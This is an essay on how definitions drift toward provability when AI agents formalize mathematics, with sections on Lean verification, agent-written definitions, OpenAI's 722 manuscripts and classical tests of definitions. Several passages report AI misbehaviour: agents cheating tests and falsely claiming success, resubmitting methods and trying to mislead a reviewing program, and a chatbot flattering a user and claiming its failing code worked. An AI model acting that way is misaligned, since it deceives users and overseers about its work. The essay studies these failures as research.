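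Once Bloom has approved a statement, a program called Comparator accepts a proof of it only if the theorem and every definition it depends on are identical to the approved copies. If Comparator didn't check the definitions, an agent could keep the conjecture's wording but redefine one of its terms to make it trivially true. Comparator also rejects proofs that contain placeholders or extra assumptions, and it rechecks the whole proof in a separate environment that the agent can't reach.

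Adamczewski and Bloom write that people still have to trust only Lean's core checker, Comparator and the sandbox that Comparator runs in. This is correct for cheating by the solver. But the result also depends on whether the approved statement says what Erdős meant, and for that people have to trust Bloom and the library's contributors. Few people are better placed to judge than Bloom, who has spent years collecting these problems, but this kind of checking takes an expert's time for every statement.

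The protection was good enough to make the scores meaningful. With a limit of $300 for each conjecture, GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68, and four other models settled none. Astra settled three more in additional attempts, some with larger budgets. For one of the settled conjectures, Problem 74, the proof seems to achieve more than the formal statement covers. The problem concerns graphs in which any finite part needs only two colours once a few lines are deleted. Astra proved that if the number of lines one has to delete grows slowly enough with the size of the part, three colours are enough for the whole graph. The Lean theorem establishes only that some such slow rate exists, but the argument appears to identify a particular rate, which people had to read the proof to notice.

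### Definitions that agents write for themselves

Epoch's method works for conjectures that people can state with existing definitions or short additional ones. Larger projects need new definitions, which an AI agent building the proof also has to write. *Sorries Are Not the Hard Part* (Ilin and Nugent, 2026) studied how well one agent wrote them. The title refers to "sorry", a marker that lets Lean accept a file with a missing proof. A project is complete when none remain.

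Ilin and Nugent asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to formalize a textbook proof of Grothendieck's vanishing theorem. The theorem is, roughly, that certain algebraic measurements of a space are zero in degrees above the space's dimension. The researchers wrote the theorem's statement themselves, using only definitions from mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, so the agent could not make the theorem trivial by inventing its own definitions. After nine days in the spring of 2026, the agent had a proof with no gaps in about 5,000 lines of Lean.

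One of the two, an expert on mathlib, then spent a week reviewing the code. Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, worked through the resulting checklist for two weeks, and the expert reviewed the result. The second version had clearer files and more general theorems wherever the expert had asked for them. For example, the agent had sometimes planned to prove that x equals y but proved only "if x is 0, then y is 0", because the rest of the proof needed nothing more. It restored the general versions on request, but it didn't find similar problems by itself.

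Definitions were the weakest part of both versions, and they did not noticeably improve. The agent had written 62 of its own, and the expert thought only one was done the right way. That one extended an existing mathlib construction from open sets to closed sets, and the agent probably copied the surrounding material from the existing version. Many of the others were too narrow or unnecessary. One was just a new name for a number being less than a space's dimension, which anyone can write directly with the "less than" sign. Such a definition confuses readers and can make Lean's automatic proof tools fail, because they depend on how a statement is written and may not match a familiar fact under a new name.

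People had fixed the main statement and Lean had checked the proof, so the theorem was true and meant what it should, and the agent's definitions were not necessarily unfaithful. But they were not very useful outside this proof, because the agent had written only what the proof needed. This is an extreme case of choosing definitions for what one can prove with them. Lakatos expected a good concept that came out of one proof to turn up in others, and the expert saw little chance of this for 61 of the 62. Ilin and Nugent grant that an agent might be able to search a large stock of such results and reuse some of them, in which case narrow definitions would be less of a drawback than they are in a library for people.

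This is one project with one reviewer, who is one of the paper's two authors and knew which version was which. Ilin and Nugent do not claim that other projects would go the same way. The contrast within the project is still informative, because the same agents, given the same review, fixed specific faults in theorems but hardly improved their definitions. They came closer to the library's standards when the expert made a narrower request, for basic lemmas about the dimension of a space, which is a much simpler notion than the measurements in the theorem.

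### Where agents choose to work

Gyevnár and DeDeo (2026), in *Autonomous AI Agents Systematically Diverge From Human Preferences in Proof Formalization*, let agents decide what to do, whereas Ilin and Nugent told their agent which theorem to prove. They collected the commits (saved sets of changes) from nine projects in which people had formalized mathematics in Lean. For each commit, they gave an agent the project as it stood just before, asked it to take the next step, and compared its changes with the ones people had made. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 (through Codex).

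| | Claude | Gemini | Codex | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited items that contained a marked gap | 92% | 80% | 59% | 19% |
| Edited items with no link to anything else edited in the same commit | 77% | 69% | 82% | 38% |
| Median number of characters changed in an edited item | 150 | 84 | 103 | 20 |

Gyevnár and DeDeo call all the edited items definitions, including lemmas and theorems. Their figures therefore show that agents mostly fill in missing proofs, but give little evidence of how well agents define concepts.

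The finding matters for meaning because people often leave a gap on purpose. The lemma may be false as it stands, or they may expect to reword it once they know what the rest of the proof needs. Gyevnár and DeDeo found that people later changed the signature, the part that states what an item claims or constructs, in 25% of the items with gaps that Codex chose to edit and 48% of those that Claude chose. So the agents were often working on statements that the project would not keep. A valid proof of such a statement can be wasted, and it may make people reluctant to change the statement.

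Compared with people, agents also tended to work more on items close to the axioms or the main result, and less on the intermediate lemmas that connect them or on items with unusual statements. Gyevnár and DeDeo point out that the intermediate lemmas usually contain a proof's main ideas, and that the choice of these lemmas makes a formal proof match a particular human argument. They also worry that people who want help from agents will start writing shorter, more predictable statements, because agents are more likely to work on those. People would then be adapting their mathematics to what machines can easily prove, much as a researcher may adapt a definition to the theorem.

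The comparison has several weaknesses. The instruction was vague, and Gyevnár and DeDeo acknowledge that an agent could reasonably take a marked gap as a request for help. A clear instruction to improve the statements might have led to different edits. The figures for people are averages over projects with 1 to 61 contributors. The agents may also have seen later versions of the projects in their training data, though Gyevnár and DeDeo argue that this, if anything, makes the agents look more like people than they are. They also see a possible benefit, since many people would be glad to hand over the tedious work of filling routine gaps.

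### The 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. According to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, they contain 372 groups of related results, which the company selected after giving the model about 4,000 problems. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results came with a Lean formalization.

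Much of the criticism concerned whether the proofs were valid. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs contain errors, which may be serious. He is mainly worried about the results without a Lean proof. Formalizing them would settle whether they are correct, as long as the formal statements match the claims in the manuscripts.

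Some of the corrections affected the claims themselves. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports, citing Retraction Watch, a site that tracks withdrawn research, that OpenAI revised 14 other manuscripts to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. When a hypothesis changes, the theorem covers different cases from those readers first thought. Mint also notes that mathematicians still have to examine the assumptions and significance of results that have passed a formal check. In a paper on the Navier–Stokes problem that Gyevnár and DeDeo cite, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen argue that checking a machine translation in Lean does not guarantee that the original proof is correct. OpenAI had announced a solution to a case of that problem in September.

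People can't compare a formal statement with a claim they don't understand. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found one of his favourite problems among those solved but could not follow the paper. The colleague said that as a journal editor he would have thrown it away. The quality of the texts seems to vary. Infobae reports that Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them AI slop, while Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the ones he had looked at were better than that at citing other people's work.

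Several mathematicians also told *Scientific American* that some of the questions were very specific or went against what experts believed. They doubted that anyone at OpenAI had thought of these questions and suggested that the model had posed them itself. According to Infobae, OpenAI did not answer the magazine's question about this. If the mathematicians are right, those results lack a safeguard that the Erdős problems had. Feng and colleagues could find the 50 misreadings because Erdős had written about his problems and experts knew what he was after. When a model supplies both the question and the theorem, there is no earlier question to compare the theorem with, and mathematicians can only ask whether the result is worth knowing.

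## Would AI research strengthen or weaken the pull toward provable definitions?

AI systems can now pose a question, define its terms and prove a theorem about them, so it matters which definitions they tend to choose. They might drift further toward provable definitions than human researchers do, because developers can reward proofs much more easily than they can reward good definitions. AI might instead reduce the drift, because researchers who can get proofs with little effort have less reason to simplify their concepts. Nobody has tested either prediction directly, but there is evidence for some steps in the arguments.

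### Why drift might grow

The pessimistic argument has four premises, and the evidence for them is uneven:

- Proofs are cheap to reward, and faithful definitions are not. This has good evidence.
- Training pushes a system towards whatever earns the reward. This has good evidence in general, but little for the choice of definitions.
- AI systems will try many more definitions than people would. This is mostly conjecture, though they already produce proofs and methods in large numbers.
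- People won't be able to read them all. This has good evidence in mathematics.

The difference in effort comes from how people check the work. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) call a task crisp if experts can verify success and reliably agree about it, as they can with a mathematical proof. Fuzzy tasks lack clear criteria. Some are still easy to supervise, such as deciding whether a photograph contains a bus, but human judgment is systematically flawed on others, such as deciding what a test result implies about the safety of an AI system. Deciding whether a definition of power is faithful is probably another task of this second kind. In Epoch's benchmark of Erdős problems, a program could check every proof, but Bloom had to judge the statements himself.

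There is also evidence that AI systems will satisfy a test without doing the task. Bowkis and colleagues report that, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tries to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely reports success in 29% of samples. A system could pick a convenient definition without cheating, because human researchers openly do the same. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) raises the related worry that systems trained only on formal correctness could write "odorless" proofs, which look well written but lack the context that human authors tend to supply.

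That is a prediction, and the closest evidence comes from the specialized translators, which often turned false steps into provable statements, probably because they were trained on Lean proofs. But those systems were translating other people's claims, not choosing concepts.

Trying more definitions strengthens the selection for those that give neat theorems. At Anthropic, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents propose 1,601 methods for training safer models. They warn that the best of roughly 150 scores is biased upwards because some high scores are luck. A researcher who tried 150 definitions, rather than the five a person might try by hand, and kept the one with the neatest theorem would make a similar selection, but for convenience as well as luck.

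The mathematician Terence Tao notes in *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) that sites such as the Erdős problems database already hold dozens of AI-generated proofs. For a substantial number of these, no expert has volunteered to check the proof, and several submitters say they aren't qualified to. AI-written texts often lack an overview that would help a reader decide whether to continue. Tao adds that a proof can be too slick, presenting routine and hard steps as equally easy.

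AI-written proofs are also long. In *Studying proof data with proof theory*, Aryal (2026) measured how much formal proofs save by proving something once and reusing it. Proofs in mathlib achieved 73% of the possible saving, and AI-written proofs achieved 31%. Among proofs that didn't use automatic tools, the figures were 86% and 55%. A long proof can still use a faithful definition, but it leaves people less time to examine that definition.

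*The Industrialization of Noise* (2026) argues that a machine's proof becomes mathematics only once people have criticized it, removed the bloat and understood it. Human attention is limited, so most machine-made proofs will go unread. That is reassuring for mathematics, where an unread definition does little harm, but less so for AI safety, where a company might cite hundreds of results when deciding whether to release a system and rely on a theorem whose definitions nobody there had read.

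Adding up such results creates another problem if they share an assumption, as Bowkis and colleagues illustrate. Suppose ten papers each prove that a new system won't seek power, and each has a 20% chance of being irrelevant to the real system. If these chances are independent, the probability that all ten are irrelevant is about one in ten million. But if the only doubt is about a definition of power that all ten use, the probability is 20%. Bowkis and colleagues also expect research agents to start inventing the measures that other agents optimize, so a flaw in one measure would spread to all the work built on it.

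### Why drift might shrink

The optimistic argument is that AI could weaken the pull by making proofs easier to find. Turner's focus on optimal policies and Lindell's use of an abstract group both simplified the proofs but left out things that mattered. If a machine could prove theorems about agents that are merely competent, or about protocols with all their details, researchers could keep the features they now drop.

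Making proofs easier to find would also help researchers discard bad definitions. Soares and colleagues had to work out for themselves that utility indifference fails their requirements. A strong prover could test many proposals against the same requirements and find a counterexample for each one that fails. It could also help people who follow Goldreich's advice to define what they want first and then find out whether anything satisfies the definition.

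Some mathematicians already describe such gains. *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026), on AI-guided proofs in Banach space theory, a branch of analysis, argues that AI makes it easier to explore many routes through a problem. Many routes will fail and others will need substantial repair, but even the failures may help people find a solution sooner. The benefit depends on having enough experts to verify and repair the arguments and put them in context.

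Making proofs easier to produce reduces drift only if researchers take advantage of this to improve their definitions, instead of proving more theorems about the definitions they have. Ilin and Nugent found that better provers don't automatically write better definitions. The optimistic argument is therefore strongest where people choose the definitions and machines do the proving. Even there, proofs of hard conjectures are still scarce, as the scores on Epoch's benchmark show.

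### A calculation with 100 definitions

A made-up example shows what each side gets right. Suppose researchers have 100 candidate definitions of a concept, 10 of them faithful, and keep every one for which a machine can prove the theorem they want. A weak prover can prove it for 10% of the faithful definitions and 50% of the others, while a strong prover can do so for 90% of the faithful definitions and 95% of the others.

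| | Faithful definitions kept | Unfaithful definitions kept | Faithful share of those kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak prover | 1 of 10 | 45 of 90 | 1/46, about 2% |
| Strong prover | 9 of 10 | 85.5 of 90 | 9/94.5, about 9.5% |

The optimists are right that the strong prover is a great improvement. Someone with time to read 20 surviving theorems, chosen at random, would expect about two to have faithful definitions, up from fewer than one. But the strong prover also nearly doubles the number of theorems about unfaithful definitions, from 45 to 85.5, as the pessimists say.

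Neither prover raises the faithful share above the 10% it started from. In general:

- odds after proving = odds before × (success rate on faithful definitions / success rate on unfaithful ones)

The odds that a definition is faithful start at 1 to 9. With the weak prover, they are multiplied by 0.1/0.5, which gives 1 to 45, and with the strong one by 0.9/0.95, which gives 1 to 9.5. A perfect prover would leave them unchanged. The share of faithful definitions can rise above 10% only if they are easier to prove things about than the rest. With success rates of 90% on faithful definitions and 60% on the rest, for example, it would be about 14%.

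That may happen within mathematics, where a good concept such as uniform convergence makes several theorems provable at once. But concepts such as power and corrigibility come from outside mathematics, and in the cases above the more faithful definitions were usually harder to work with.

Producing more candidate definitions at the same success rates doesn't change the share of theorems that rest on unfaithful definitions, so a reader who picks theorems at random is no worse off. But it does make it easier for someone who wants a particular conclusion to find a theorem that supports it. Suppose one unfaithful definition in a hundred leads to a theorem that a dangerous system is safe. Among 90 unfaithful definitions, the chance of at least one such theorem is about 60%. Among 9,000, there will be about 90 such theorems.

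The calculation also assumes that the candidates stay the same, but training on proofs could change which ones a system proposes. Suppose each new batch of candidates has the same share of faithful definitions as the rewarded definitions in the previous batch. With the weak prover, that share falls from 10% to 2% after one round and 0.4% after two. With the strong prover, it falls more slowly, to about 6% after ten rounds and below 1% after 45.

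The strong prover would choose faithful definitions less often if developers rewarded speed. If proofs about a faithful definition take ten times as long, a system would earn ten times as many rewards per hour from unfaithful ones. People can prevent this by settling the definition before the machine starts work, as Adamczewski and Bloom did for the Erdős problems. They could do this because somebody knew what Erdős had meant.

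### Alignment research without a known answer

Alignment researchers often have no such authority to ask. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. In "number-go-up" work, they check whether a measurement improved. In "normal science", which for him includes mathematics, they rely on experiments or formal methods. In "conceptual research", they can only think and argue, and he thinks humanity has a weak record of judging such work. He gives attempts to formalize agency as an example.

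A paper such as Turner's therefore falls into two of these groups, because people can check the theorem as mathematics, but whether POWER is a good definition is a conceptual question. Carlsmith is especially optimistic about automating research that people can test by experiment or check with formal methods, and in a paper like this only the proof fits that description.

He also suggests that automated researchers could first do a great deal of experimental work on methods for supervising AI systems, and people could then use the best methods to supervise conceptual work. For example, developers could keep recent results in string theory out of a system's training data, ask physicists from other fields to reproduce them with the system's help, and see which methods of supervision worked. He admits that this is harder in philosophy, where the true answers are less accessible.

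In the online discussion of *Can we safely automate alignment research*, a commenter objected that ordinary science also depends heavily on conceptual progress. If that is right, companies have a commercial reason to build AI systems that are good at conceptual work. But experiments would still eventually correct a biologist's bad concept. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, the medium nineteenth-century physicists thought carried light until experiments and then special relativity forced them to abandon the idea. They doubt that alignment researchers can rely on such corrections, because the observation that exposes a bad concept might be a dangerous system misbehaving after release.

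### Measurable failures and open questions

The experiment at Anthropic is good evidence of what AI agents can do in research when people have already defined the goal. Chen and colleagues chose ten faults in language models, such as deception, and several existing benchmarks to measure each. Teams of five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 then proposed training methods, tried them on small models and saw the scores. For all ten faults, the leading method also improved the model on another benchmark that the agents had never seen.

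For comparison, 28 researchers with experience in AI safety each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. Their ideas covered seven of the faults, and the agents' best method did better on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Starting from a human idea didn't help the agents. The comparison favored the agents, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result.

The benchmarks act as definitions here. The ones for power seeking measure whether a model takes harmful actions or covertly acquires things for a gratuitous advantage. This is closer than POWER to what people fear, but it covers only the situations in the benchmarks. Chen and colleagues guarded against overfitting by scoring each method on three to five benchmarks and combining the scores with a geometric mean. If a method closes 60% of the gap to a perfect score on two benchmarks and none of it on a third,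 the ordinary average is 40% but the geometric mean is zero. When agents optimized only one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to new tests. This suggests that several imperfect definitions of one concept, used together, are much harder to satisfy by accident than any one of them.

Monitoring found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, and in eight it had tried to mislead the program that reviewed proposals. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from cheating, but they note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. They also say the results may not extend to open-ended research that people find hard to supervise.

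Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested that kind of research, mainly with the same model. They gave an agent the main question from each of two unpublished papers, with six days and a $3,000 budget for model use per question. One question was about the structure of the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when tabular data have shifted away from what a model was built for. The original authors graded the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

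The agents did all the engineering, and their first hypotheses resembled the authors' own early ideas. When automated reviewers criticized the work, the agents narrowed their claims and added caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. David Africa, one of the graders, observed that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one". In the project on tables, the agent failed to build a detector and then argued that no such detector could exist. Researchers who add conditions until a theorem is true can likewise end up with a claim that is easier to defend but no longer answers the question.

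The personas paper also had a problem with its definitions. Africa called one of its measures weak and potentially circular. The agent's own automated reviewer had flagged that a fixed list of words might measure topic rather than verbosity, but the agent had not fixed the problem.

Kirgis and colleagues think a reliable automated reviewer could provide the reward in training. But both papers their reviewer judged were bad, so they couldn't tell whether it could recognize quality or would have rejected any paper. One outside reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited that recommendation in their final reports. A system trained with such a lenient reviewer would gain little reward by fixing its definitions.

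Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempts to mislead the reviewers, and the agents dropped marketable claims in favour of negative results. Both results count against the pessimists. But the study covered only two questions, the graders knew that AI had written the papers, and some of the lead researchers were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. A rerun of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways, though that agent found more realistic data. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer models.

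### Theories that nobody in the conversation can check

The graders in that study were experts, but Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Toronto who had not finished high school, had no such help when he asked ChatGPT about pi in May 2025. DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*, a reprint of a New York Times report, describes how the conversation led over three weeks to "Chronoarithmics", a theory in which numbers "emerge" over time. Brooks asked more than 50 times whether the work was real, and ChatGPT reassured him each time. It also wrote programs meant to break encryption and claimed success when they made little progress.

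Tao told the newspaper that the theory blurred precise mathematical terms with informal interpretations of the same words, and that the chatbot's long, structured replies made it look rigorous. The researchers in the earlier cases at least had valid theorems about the wrong concept, but Brooks had none. One likely cause is that developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings, and people tend to like praise. If so, rewarding approval can produce formal-looking work that proves nothing.

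When Brooks described his discoveries to Google's Gemini in a fresh conversation, it told him that the chance of their being real was close to zero. But when the newspaper had Gemini and Anthropic's Claude continue parts of the original exchange, both encouraged him as ChatGPT had. An AI system may therefore judge a theory much better if it didn't help develop it.

This was one extreme case, with models from 2025, but other people have had similar experiences. Michigan Public (2026) reports that affected users now support one another in a group. *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn’t real* warns that many more people have been fooled than have made real discoveries. Models can also overpraise professional-looking work. *We are in the era of Science Slop* describes a paper produced with a GPT model. Gemini 3.0 called the paper a breakthrough until the person using Gemini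 pointed out that others had already done the work.

### Philosophical competence

Even experts disagree about the answers to philosophical questions. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography and decision theory, first tried to formalize rational choice. In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* he recalls that he and others made some progress but found a full solution very hard. He then asked what philosophers are doing when they produce such theories, and whether AI systems will need to do it well. He was puzzled that almost nobody else was working on this.

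*Could AI help solve philosophy*, Forethought's interview with Dai, discusses whether AI systems' philosophical and strategic competence will inevitably lag behind their abilities in coding, mathematics and science. Dai thinks people understand how science works better than how philosophy works. If he is right, developers know how to reward a proof but not exactly what to reward in a definition of rationality. Dai has suggested using a pause in AI development to work on the problem.

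Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* gives three reasons for optimism. Philosophers don't need experiments, so AI systems could make progress quickly. Superintelligent systems might find clever ways to make AI philosophically competent. And machines can plausibly imitate whatever allows people to know things about philosophy. The lack of experiments helps less than the first reason suggests, because experiments can also expose mistakes.

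Training AI to imitate human judgments is a better reason for hope. Carlsmith thinks analytic philosophers largely agree on what counts as good work, even when they disagree about the answers, so developers would have something to train on. But a system trained on these judgments would also learn any preference for clean theorems they contain.

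## Ways to check a definition against its concept

Philosophers, logicians and programmers test definitions in several ways that don't depend on how many theorems follow from them. These tests all rely at some point on a person who understands the concept, and they differ mainly in how much that person has to judge, and when.

### Conditions written before the definition

Tarski decided in advance that a definition of truth had to imply every statement of the form "'Snow is white' is true if and only if snow is white". Defining true sentences as those in a certain encyclopedia would fail this test if the encyclopedia contained a mistake or omitted a fact.

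Only one set of sentences can meet Tarski's condition. If two definitions meet it, "Snow is white" is true under each exactly when snow is white, so they agree about that sentence, and the same holds for every other sentence. The condition also exposed a problem in the everyday concept. In a language that can describe its own sentences, someone can write "This sentence is not true", and the condition requires that sentence to be true exactly when it isn't. Tarski therefore limited his definition to formal languages that can't describe the truth of their own sentences.

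Most lists of conditions are much weaker than the one for truth. Researchers used the five requirements for corrigibility to find several faults in utility indifference, but Holtman's agent met all five and was still less corrigible than he wanted. Researchers can test a list by asking whether two definitions that classify some cases differently could both meet it. This is possible with the list for corrigibility but not with the one for truth. Even a weak list is more useful if the researcher writes it before the definition, because then nobody can choose the conditions to suit the definition.

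### Agreement with clear cases

People who can't state the conditions for a concept can often still sort examples of it, and a definition should sort them the same way. For example, logicians tried to define which functions of whole numbers a person can calculate by following rules. The primitive recursive functions are, roughly, those a program can compute if it fixes the number of passes through each loop before the loop starts. They include addition, multiplication, powers, a test for prime numbers and almost any other calculable function that comes to mind.

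The primitive recursive functions leave out some functions that people can calculate, as a standard proof shows. The recipes for all the primitive recursive functions with one input can be put in a numbered list, f₀, f₁, f₂ and so on, which lets us define d(n) = fₙ(n) + 1. Anyone can calculate d(7) by finding recipe 7, applying it to 7 and adding 1. But d differs from each fₙ at n, so it isn't primitive recursive. *Squeezing arguments* (Smith, 2010) cites this proof as evidence that mathematicians can prove things about informal concepts.

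This argument does not apply to a wider class, the recursive functions, because some recipes of the wider kind never finish, and no procedure can list exactly the ones that always do. Church's Thesis is the claim that the recursive functions are exactly the calculable ones. Smith gives two reasons to believe it: nobody has found a counterexample, and several quite different attempts to make the concept exact have led to the same class. He adds that neither reason is a proof. The primitive recursive functions show why, since it took a calculable function constructed for the purpose to reveal that the class was incomplete.

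When a definition conflicts with a judgment about a case, people can also revise the judgment. *Criteria for logical formalization* (2013) describes the search for an adequate formalization as a search for reflective equilibrium, the philosopher Nelson Goodman's term for adjusting general rules and particular judgments to each other until they fit. Zoologists had good reasons for revising their judgment when they stopped counting whales as fish, but Lakatos's pupil Delta revised his to save a theorem. Researchers who reclassify an awkward case should therefore be able to give a reason that doesn't depend on the theorem.

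### The squeezing argument

The logician Georg Kreisel thought people could sometimes prove that an exact definition covers the same cases as an informal concept. According to Dean and Kurokawa's *On the methodology of informal rigour* (2021), he argued in the 1960s that formal rigour can show whether a derivation follows the rules, but not which rules or concepts to choose, and he wanted a different kind of rigour for that choice. He granted that a first look at an old concept nearly always turns up ambiguities, which makes people suspect that the word has no definite meaning. But he thought that in many cases a few distinctions were enough to get decisive results.

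His main example was logical validity. Informally, an argument is valid because of its form if its premises can't be true while its conclusion is false, whatever its non-logical words mean and whatever collection of things it is about. The textbook definition covers only collections that are sets. Some collections, such as the collection of all sets, are too large to be sets, so an argument might conceivably meet the textbook definition and still fail for one of them.

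Smith sets out Kreisel's reasoning for first-order logic, the standard logic of "all", "some", "and", "or" and "not". It has three steps:

- Every provable argument is valid. Each rule of a standard proof system preserves truth whatever the words mean, so a chain of such rules does too.
- No valid argument has a counterexample in the whole numbers. If someone can reinterpret the words to be about whole numbers so that the premises are true and the conclusion false, the argument isn't valid.
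- Every argument without a counterexample in the whole numbers is provable. This is a mathematical theorem, which follows from the usual proof that first-order logic is complete.

Every provable argument is therefore valid, and no valid argument has a whole-number counterexample. Since the two exactly defined classes, the provable arguments and those without whole-number counterexamples, are the same, the valid arguments must be that class too. This reasoning does not require deciding how large a collection may be.

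The argument "All whales are mammals, and some mammals sing, so some whales sing" is invalid, as a reinterpretation of its terms shows. Let "whale" mean a multiple of 4, "mammal" an even number, and "sings" being equal to 2. The premises are true because all multiples of 4 are even and 2 is even, but the conclusion is false because 2 is not a multiple of 4. The completeness theorem guarantees that every first-order argument without a proof has a counterexample of this kind.

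The method needs one exact condition that is clearly sufficient for the concept to apply, another that is clearly necessary, and a proof that the two are equivalent. Usually the two conditions aren't equivalent. For example, being over seven feet is sufficient for a man to be tall and being at least five feet is necessary, but most men are in between.

Smith also objects to the philosopher Hartry Field's claim that the squeezing argument captures the intuitive notion of validity, because he doubts that there is a single such notion. People disagree about whether a contradiction implies that the moon is made of cheese, and about whether "The cup contains water" validly implies "The cup contains H₂O molecules". Someone has to settle such questions before making a squeezing argument, and ordinary thinking supports different answers equally well. *Squeezing arguments and the plurality of informal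 notions* likewise argues that these arguments don't single out one informal notion.

Another limit of the squeezing argument appears in Aristotle's logic. *Validity, the squeezing argument and alternative semantic systems*, by Andrade-Lotero and Dutilh Novaes, studies several ways of interpreting its sentences in mathematical structures. These interpretations are not equivalent, but the same proof system proves exactly the arguments that are valid under each one. So people can agree about which arguments are valid without agreeing about what the sentences describe. The squeezing argument is still valuable because accepting two simple conditions takes much less judgment than accepting a whole definition.

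### Turing's human computer

Smith's *Squeezing Church’s Thesis Again* (2010) defends an informal proof of Church's Thesis, though he admits that few people share his view. The argument that did most to persuade logicians came from Alan Turing in 1936, when a "computer" was a person who did calculations. Turing asked what such a person can do at each step:

- The person writes on squared paper. A single long strip would do just as well, because the two dimensions of a page aren't essential.
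- The person uses a limited number of symbols. With infinitely many, some would look too alike to tell apart.
- The person can take in only a limited number of squares at once. Nobody can tell at a glance whether two very long rows of nines are the same length.
- The person has a limited number of relevant states of mind, for much the same reason as with symbols. Someone who stops for a break can replace the state of mind with a written note saying how to continue.

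At each step of a calculation, a person changes a symbol or looks at squares a limited distance away, and then enters a new state of mind. A simple machine can do all of this, so it can calculate anything the person can.

Turing's analysis is a good model because he gave a reason why each simplification loses nothing that matters. Dean and Kurokawa quote Kreisel's description of it as one of the more important achievements of mathematical logic. Lindell's proof about Bluetooth left out the coordinates of the points. Anyone arguing explicitly that the coordinates didn't matter would have had to account for the six-digit number, which the devices computed from one of the coordinates.

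Turing acknowledged that all such arguments ultimately appeal to intuition. His own argument covers only people who follow rules with unlimited time and paper, so a reader who wants to know which calculations are practical needs a different definition.

### Shannon's use of the word "information"

In 1948 the engineer Claude Shannon defined a measure of the information that a source of messages produces:

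- H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

Here p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities of the possible messages. A fair coin produces 1 bit per toss, and a coin that lands heads 90% of the time produces about 0.47. Shannon listed three reasonable conditions for such a measure and proved that only this formula meets them, apart from the choice of unit. But he said the definition's real justification was its implications, which include his results on how fast people can send messages over a noisy line.

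Shannon also stated near the start of the paper that the meaning of a message is irrelevant to the engineering problem. By his measure, a page of random letters carries more information than a page of a contract, because the letters are harder to predict. The measure would be absurd as an account of what readers learn, but it is the number an engineer needs to transmit either page without errors.

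Shannon warned readers that his theory of information does not deal with meaning. A warning like this doesn't make a definition more faithful, but it takes only a sentence and shows readers which concept the definition leaves out. It helps less when people learn of the result second-hand. In 1956 Shannon complained that researchers in other fields were applying his theory too freely, and warned that exciting words such as "information" and "entropy" would not solve all their problems.

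### Why two-way provability is too weak

Programs can do some of the checking for translations into Lean. If people already trust one formal version of a statement, a proving program can test a new version by trying to prove that each version implies the other. Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues (2026), in *SemantEq*, explain why this test accepts too much. "5 is a prime number" and "the square root of 2 is irrational" are unrelated, but Lean's library contains proofs of both, so the program can show that the first implies the second by ignoring the first and proving the second from the library. Any two theorems therefore imply each other, and a stronger prover will accept more wrong translations. The test is more informative for open conjectures, because the program can't simply prove either side.

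Li and colleagues instead require a chain of small steps from each statement to the other. They permit four kinds of step:

- rearranging the logic, such as swapping two claims joined by "and";
- rewriting with an equation or an "if and only if" statement from Lean's library, such as the rule that dividing a sum by 90 is the same as dividing each term by 90;
- changing variables, such as replacing "every number" with a particular number;
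- weakening, such as dropping one of two claims joined by "and".

None of these steps lets the program prove the target from scratch, but there is a loophole. Some library equations hold only under certain conditions, and a prover can use unrelated facts to meet those conditions. The programs therefore restrict such facts and also inspect the finished proof. For example, one check removes the starting statement and rejects the proof if it still works.

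They tested the search program on 1,303 pairs of statements. It accepted 242 of the 369 equivalent pairs (65.6%) and none of the others. An earlier program, BEq+, accepted 61.8% of the equivalent pairs, and 95.8% of the pairs it accepted were equivalent. Li and colleagues had changed 102 of the benchmark's labels from equivalent to non-equivalent. They reviewed 88 of these because their own programs had failed to match the pairs. Choosing pairs this way could have favoured their method, although a person made every final decision. With the original labels, the program accepted 51.4% of the equivalent pairs and still accepted no non-equivalent ones.

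GPT-5.6 Sol was also asked to write the proofs. Two of the four prompts asked only for proofs that Lean would accept, and with these the model proved both directions for 43 and 45 of the 104 non-equivalent pairs. For each of those pairs, a program that inspected the proofs rejected at least one direction. With the best prompt, the program approved both directions for 81.1% of 407 equivalent pairs.

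The main limitation is that somebody has to supply a trusted formal version. If that version contains a mistake, a translation with the same mistake will pass. The website's statement of Erdős problem 75 lacked a condition, so a Lean version of that statement would have been a bad reference. A rejection means only that the program didn't find an acceptable proof, so the two statements may still be equivalent.

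### Testing the consequences of a statement

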